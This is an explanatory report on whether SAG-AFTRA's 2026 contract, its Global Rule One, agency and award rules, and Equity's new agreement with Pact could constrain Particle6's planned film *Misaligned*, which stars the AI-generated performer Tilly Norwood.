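The higher approval suggests that fewer members were angry this time, but it doesn't necessarily mean they liked the rules on synthetics, because they had to accept or reject the whole package, which included annual raises of 3% and a merger of two pension plans. Some of the few board members who voted against the package objected to the merger. A spokesperson for the studios praised the union's "genuine commitment to partnership" (Screen Daily, 2026).

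The union's later television animation agreement adopts the AI improvements from the live-action contract and keeps provisions designed for voice actors, according to Lang (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. Ray (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that members ratified the agreement at the end of October.

The union got much less for vertical dramas, the phone serials that some Chinese producers already make with AI characters. American studios might well try synthetics there first. If a studio starts producing vertical dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for a meeting about terms. If the meeting fails, the contract allows the union only to publish advice for actors who negotiate on their own. For now, such dramas fall under looser rules for online programmes, which set no minimum wage.

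## Whether the union's rules reach Misaligned

SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract almost certainly doesn't cover *Misaligned*. The contract had been in force for five days when Particle6 announced the film, but there is no sign that Particle6 has signed it. If an American studio joined the film, Particle6 could still argue that an artificial heroine falls outside the rule on synthetics. The union has other ways to apply pressure, but most of them rely on people turning down jobs or leaving agencies. That pressure could make it harder to find people to work with Norwood, but it could not stop Particle6 from using the character.

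### Who would have to sign

No report of the announcement mentions a union contract or an American partner. TVBEurope's *Particle6 plans first full length artificial intelligence feature film* presents the film as Particle6's own production. A London company that hires British actors usually has no reason to sign with SAG-AFTRA.

The film could come under the contract even if Particle6 itself never signed. Producers of independent films often set up a separate company for each film, and that company signs with the unions. *Misaligned* has no announced cast or financier, so it may be months before Particle6 has to decide whether to do this.

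### How the definition applies to the film

If a signatory producer did join, the next issue would be whether Norwood is a synthetic in this film. That depends on how Particle6 divides the work between prompts and performers. IBM expects some of each:

| How the film makes Norwood | Is she a synthetic? |
|---|---|
| Prompts throughout, with a generated voice | Yes, if she passes for a real woman on screen |
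| Prompts throughout, with a human voice | No |
| A hired performer's movements, with a generated voice | Probably not |
| Some prompted scenes and some acted by a hired performer, with a generated voice | Open to dispute |

The last row is the most likely source of trouble because the definition, in the Association of Talent Agents' summary, requires "a role for which no natural performer has been hired". If Particle6 hired an actress to play Norwood for the final half-hour, a producer could argue that the role had a performer, so the rule didn't apply to any of it, even the scenes made from prompts. The union could reply that the damages clause refers to the "performance" for which a producer used the synthetic, which suggests judging the scenes separately. Otherwise a producer could avoid the rule by hiring someone for a single day.

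### An AI heroine as a "human role"

The value test covers only "a human role that would otherwise be performed by a human". According to the synopsis quoted by IBC, the broadcasting trade show and news site, the heroine of *Misaligned* is an AI being with "no real body".

Particle6's best argument comes from the wording. If "human role" meant only a part that people play, the rest of the phrase would be almost redundant. The phrase makes more sense if the character must also be human, and the character in Misaligned isn't.

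The union would answer that actresses have often played artificial women, and that the one in *Misaligned* looks like a person and becomes more like one during the film. It could also argue that if the rule covered only human characters, a studio could add one line of dialogue making a detective an android and then replace the actor. An arbitrator would probably be reluctant to allow that, and might ask whether the part calls for someone who looks and behaves like a person. The role would count as human under that test.

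The producer could still deny that a human "would otherwise" have played the part. Van der Velden created Norwood before developing a film for the character, and she may never have considered an actress. A studio that had bought the same script and drawn up a list of actresses would find this much harder to argue, because the union could ask the arbitrator to look at the list.

Before Particle6 announced *Misaligned*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that a producer might want a synthetic because "the character is itself synthetic". He was listing arguments that producers might make, and he didn't say that the union would accept this one. But he treated it as a reason that a producer would have to put to the union in bargaining, which suggests he thinks such a part still falls under the rule.

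In those talks the union would ask why a digital replica of an actress couldn't play the AI. That is a good question for most robot characters, but *Misaligned* is about Tilly Norwood. Its appeal depends on Norwood appearing as herself, much as *Being John Malkovich* (1999) depended on John Malkovich, and a replica of somebody else would make it a different film. The producer could argue that Norwood's appearance therefore adds "significant additional value", although an arbitrator might reply that it adds more to the publicity than to the film.

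As a test case, *Misaligned* would therefore favor the studios. SAG-AFTRA would do better to fight its first arbitration over a part that any actor could have played, such as an AI-generated hotel porter.

### If an American studio joins

If a signatory studio co-produced *Misaligned* under the union's contract and Norwood met the definition, the studio would have to notify the union, bargain with it and be ready to defend its choice in arbitration. The union would get a hearing, though the studio could still make all of the arguments above.

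It is less clear whether the union's rules apply if the studio works through a British company and films in London with a British cast. SAG-AFTRA's contract mainly covers performers hired in the United States, and the 2023 clause on synthetics concerned parts that the producer would otherwise have filled on the union's terms. A studio could say that the part would have gone to an Equity member on a British contract, so no SAG-AFTRA job was at stake. The union would reply that studios regularly fly American stars to London to play leads, an argument that is stronger for the heroine than for a minor character.

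A studio that only distributes the finished film probably has no obligation to the union under the rule on synthetics. The producer has to give notice before using a synthetic, and by the time a distributor buys the film, the producer has already used it. Distributors of union films often take over the duty to pay residuals, but Norwood earns none. A studio could therefore release a film with a synthetic lead that it might have had to bargain over if it had made the film itself.

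Many deals fall between the two. A studio might promise to buy the film before shooting starts, pay for most of it and approve the script. The more it controlled the production, the better the union's case for treating it as a producer.

### Global Rule One

SAG-AFTRA can also pressure a producer who hasn't signed, by keeping its members away. SAG-AFTRA's *What is Global Rule One?* states that no member may work for an employer who has not signed a basic agreement with the union, in any field where the union has a national contract. The rule "applies worldwide" and covers films.

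Until 1 May 2002 the Screen Actors Guild, which later merged into SAG-AFTRA, enforced the rule only on productions shot in the United States, according to SAG-AFTRA. A year after extending it abroad, the guild said that more than 100 foreign films had been shot on its terms that might not have been otherwise, Screen Daily reported. The guild was praising its own policy, but the number suggests that foreign producers will accept its terms when they want its members badly enough.

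Before their first day of work, members have to check that the producer has signed, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Message About Global Rule One and No Contract/No Work*. The union publishes "Do Not Work" notices against particular productions. The list in SAG-AFTRA's *Global Rule One* includes notices from May 2024 for *Darkside Witches II* and *The Shot*, and one for *The Peppermint Twist* that the union withdrew that July. No notice for *Misaligned* has been found.

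The rule's effect on *Misaligned* would depend on whom Particle6 wants to hire. A British actor who belongs only to Equity can take a part without asking SAG-AFTRA. But many British actors who work in Hollywood belong to both unions, and they would need Particle6 to sign terms covering their work. A more famous supporting cast is more likely to include such actors. If software generates the supporting cast as well, the rule would not apply to any of them.

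Signing for one actor would not necessarily oblige Particle6 to bargain over Norwood. That would depend on whether the paperwork covered the whole production or only that actor's employment. Global Rule One also doesn't forbid members to act opposite a synthetic performer, so they can play scenes with Norwood once the producer has signed.

American members can get around the rule by giving up full membership and paying reduced fees, an arrangement known as "financial core". The union then can't discipline them for taking non-union work, but they lose their vote in the union, and other actors tend to disapprove. Few established actors would do this for a part in *Misaligned*.

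### Agents and boycotts

Talent agents matter less to this film than they did to the 2025 argument, because Particle6 doesn't need an agent to cast its own character. Executives at two large agencies, Gersh and WME, said in autumn 2025 that they would not represent Norwood. Van der Velden had promised to name an agency within months, but more than a year later no name has surfaced. The union has not published any understanding with the agencies about Norwood.

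Agencies have been more willing to campaign against unauthorised copies of their clients. In November 2026 Bryan Lourd, chief executive of the agency CAA, urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The bill would give people a right to control digital replicas of themselves, but it would not affect an original character.

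Natasha Lyonne's idea of boycotting any agency that signed Norwood has a precedent. In 2019 the Writers Guild of America told its members to fire agents who refused to give up certain fees from studios. Thousands of writers did so, and by early 2021 the big agencies had agreed to the guild's terms. The law also gives actors' unions some freedom to restrict which agents their members use. In *H. A. Artists v. Actors' Equity* (1981), the US Supreme Court largely upheld the stage actors' union's system of disciplining members who used agents it hadn't approved. SAG-AFTRA could argue that an agency selling synthetic performers undercuts its members in a similar way, though no court has ruled on that.

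The union has much less freedom to pressure companies that might buy or show the film. American labour law bans most "secondary boycotts", in which a union with a grievance against one company coerces another into cutting ties with the first. If a streaming service were thinking of buying *Misaligned*, SAG-AFTRA could ask its executives not to and urge the public to stay away, but it could not pull actors from the service's other shows until the executives dropped the film. If the service has signed the union's contract, those actors have also generally promised not to strike while the contract is in force.

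So the union would have to rely mostly on persuasion. That may work on an agency, which needs its human clients and would earn little from Norwood. A distributor that expected *Misaligned* to make money would have less reason to listen.

### Prizes and advertisements

SAG-AFTRA can exclude Norwood from its own prizes without negotiating, because it owns the company that runs the Actor Awards, known until recently as the SAG Awards. Under the *Rules and Regulations* for the ceremony on 28 February 2027, "only human performances are eligible", and fully AI-generated performances are not. These rules apply to films first shown in 2026, so *Misaligned* would come under a later edition, but the union is unlikely to relax this restriction.

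The rules would not necessarily exclude the people who work on the film. An AI-enhanced performance can qualify if the performer agreed to the enhancements in line with the union's contract. If van der Velden acted the whole part and software changed her appearance, she could try to enter herself for an award. She would have to persuade the awards committee, whose decision is final, that she had "appeared" in the film, on camera or in voiceover, even though viewers saw a different face and perhaps heard a generated voice.

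Human actors in supporting roles would have an easier case. A film shot entirely abroad with a foreign cast "may be eligible". If a SAG-AFTRA member takes part, the production must employ that member on union terms. The film would also have to be shown to paying audiences for a week in one of six American areas, such as Los Angeles or Chicago.

The Academy's similar rule for the acting Oscars may matter to an actor deciding whether to appear in *Misaligned*, or to a distributor planning an awards campaign. It matters less to Particle6, since few makers of low-budget comedies expect to win acting prizes and Norwood can become famous without one.

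New York's law on synthetic performers will have even less effect on the film. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with SAG-AFTRA's support, and it took effect in June 2026. An advertiser who knowingly uses a synthetic performer must say so clearly in the advertisement or face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. But the law exempts advertisements for films if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the film does, so a trailer for *Misaligned* would not need a label.

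### Equity's ballot and its talks with Pact

Equity is the union most likely to represent the human cast of a London film. It bargains with Pact, the trade body for British film and television producers. Their agreement sets the terms for "the vast majority" of British screen work for performers, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Until now, the agreement has had no rules on AI.

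In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set to win such rules. IBC reported that 75.1% of the 7,732 eligible performers voted, and 99.6% of those said yes. While the vote was under way, Pact's Rumney (2025) called the talks "constructive" in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*.

The vote was only an "indicative" ballot, a formal way of asking members what they think, so it did not allow anyone to refuse a scan as part of industrial action. Under British law, employers can normally sue a union that organises members to break their contracts. The union is protected only if it first wins a statutory ballot, which has strict rules on who may vote, how they vote and what notice employers receive. Equity said it would hold one if Pact refused the protections it wanted.

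The indicative vote still seems to have worked. In January 2026 Pact made an improved offer with new wording on AI, according to the Morning Star, and Equity returned to the talks while keeping the threat of a statutory ballot.

Equity used the American negotiations as a benchmark. In December its general secretary, Paul Fleming, wanted terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" what SAG-AFTRA had won in 2023. Equity sent a delegation to the talks in Los Angeles in April. After SAG-AFTRA's members approved their new contract in June, Equity said its own members would accept "no less than the global industry standard". The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026) quotes Fleming's list of what that standard covers, including consent, pay, the security of replicas and "a commitment to favour human performances". Equity had already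 reached an agreement in Wales for programmes for the Welsh-language channel S4C. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* quotes Equity's description of it as one of the first of its kind in Britain.

In November Equity and Pact agreed on an offer, and Equity recommended that members accept it. Members voted from 16 to 30 November, according to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). No result had surfaced by early December. If members approved the offer, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. It could then cover the filming of *Misaligned* if Particle6 hires actors on these terms.

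Fleming called the AI terms "the best AI provisions in the business". The terms on copies of real actors look close to the American ones. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing The Guardian, says producers would have to pay for using a performer's replica and get permission for each project. They could not use the replica during a strike if the use required consent. But Equity told members that the offer lacks the explicit protection against AI training it had sought. Inquisitr reported that Equity also failed to secure safeguards on deleting replicas.

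The terms on invented characters would matter more for a film like *Misaligned*, but the published accounts say little about them. Creamer mentions safeguards that "prioritise human creativity", which may be a British version of the American principle of favouring human performances. None of the accounts mentions a duty to bargain over a synthetic or a test it must pass. Equity may have matched the American rules on replicas but not those on synthetics.

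Even a strong agreement would give Equity little power over Particle6 unless the company hired Equity members. A union can ballot only people who work for the employer in the dispute, and British law forbids sympathy action by workers elsewhere. If *Misaligned* has a large British cast, those actors could press for terms on the use of Norwood, but if it has three actors or none, Equity can do little more than criticise the film.

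The personality rights Equity wants from the government would not depend on a contract. On 30 November, Equity published an open letter asking for the rights to cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench signed it, and Equity says more than 5,000 of its members did too. The government has promised to start consulting on digital replicas before the end of the year. These rights could help Briony Monroe if she could show that Norwood copies her, but they would not stop Particle6 from making a film with a face that isn't any real person's.
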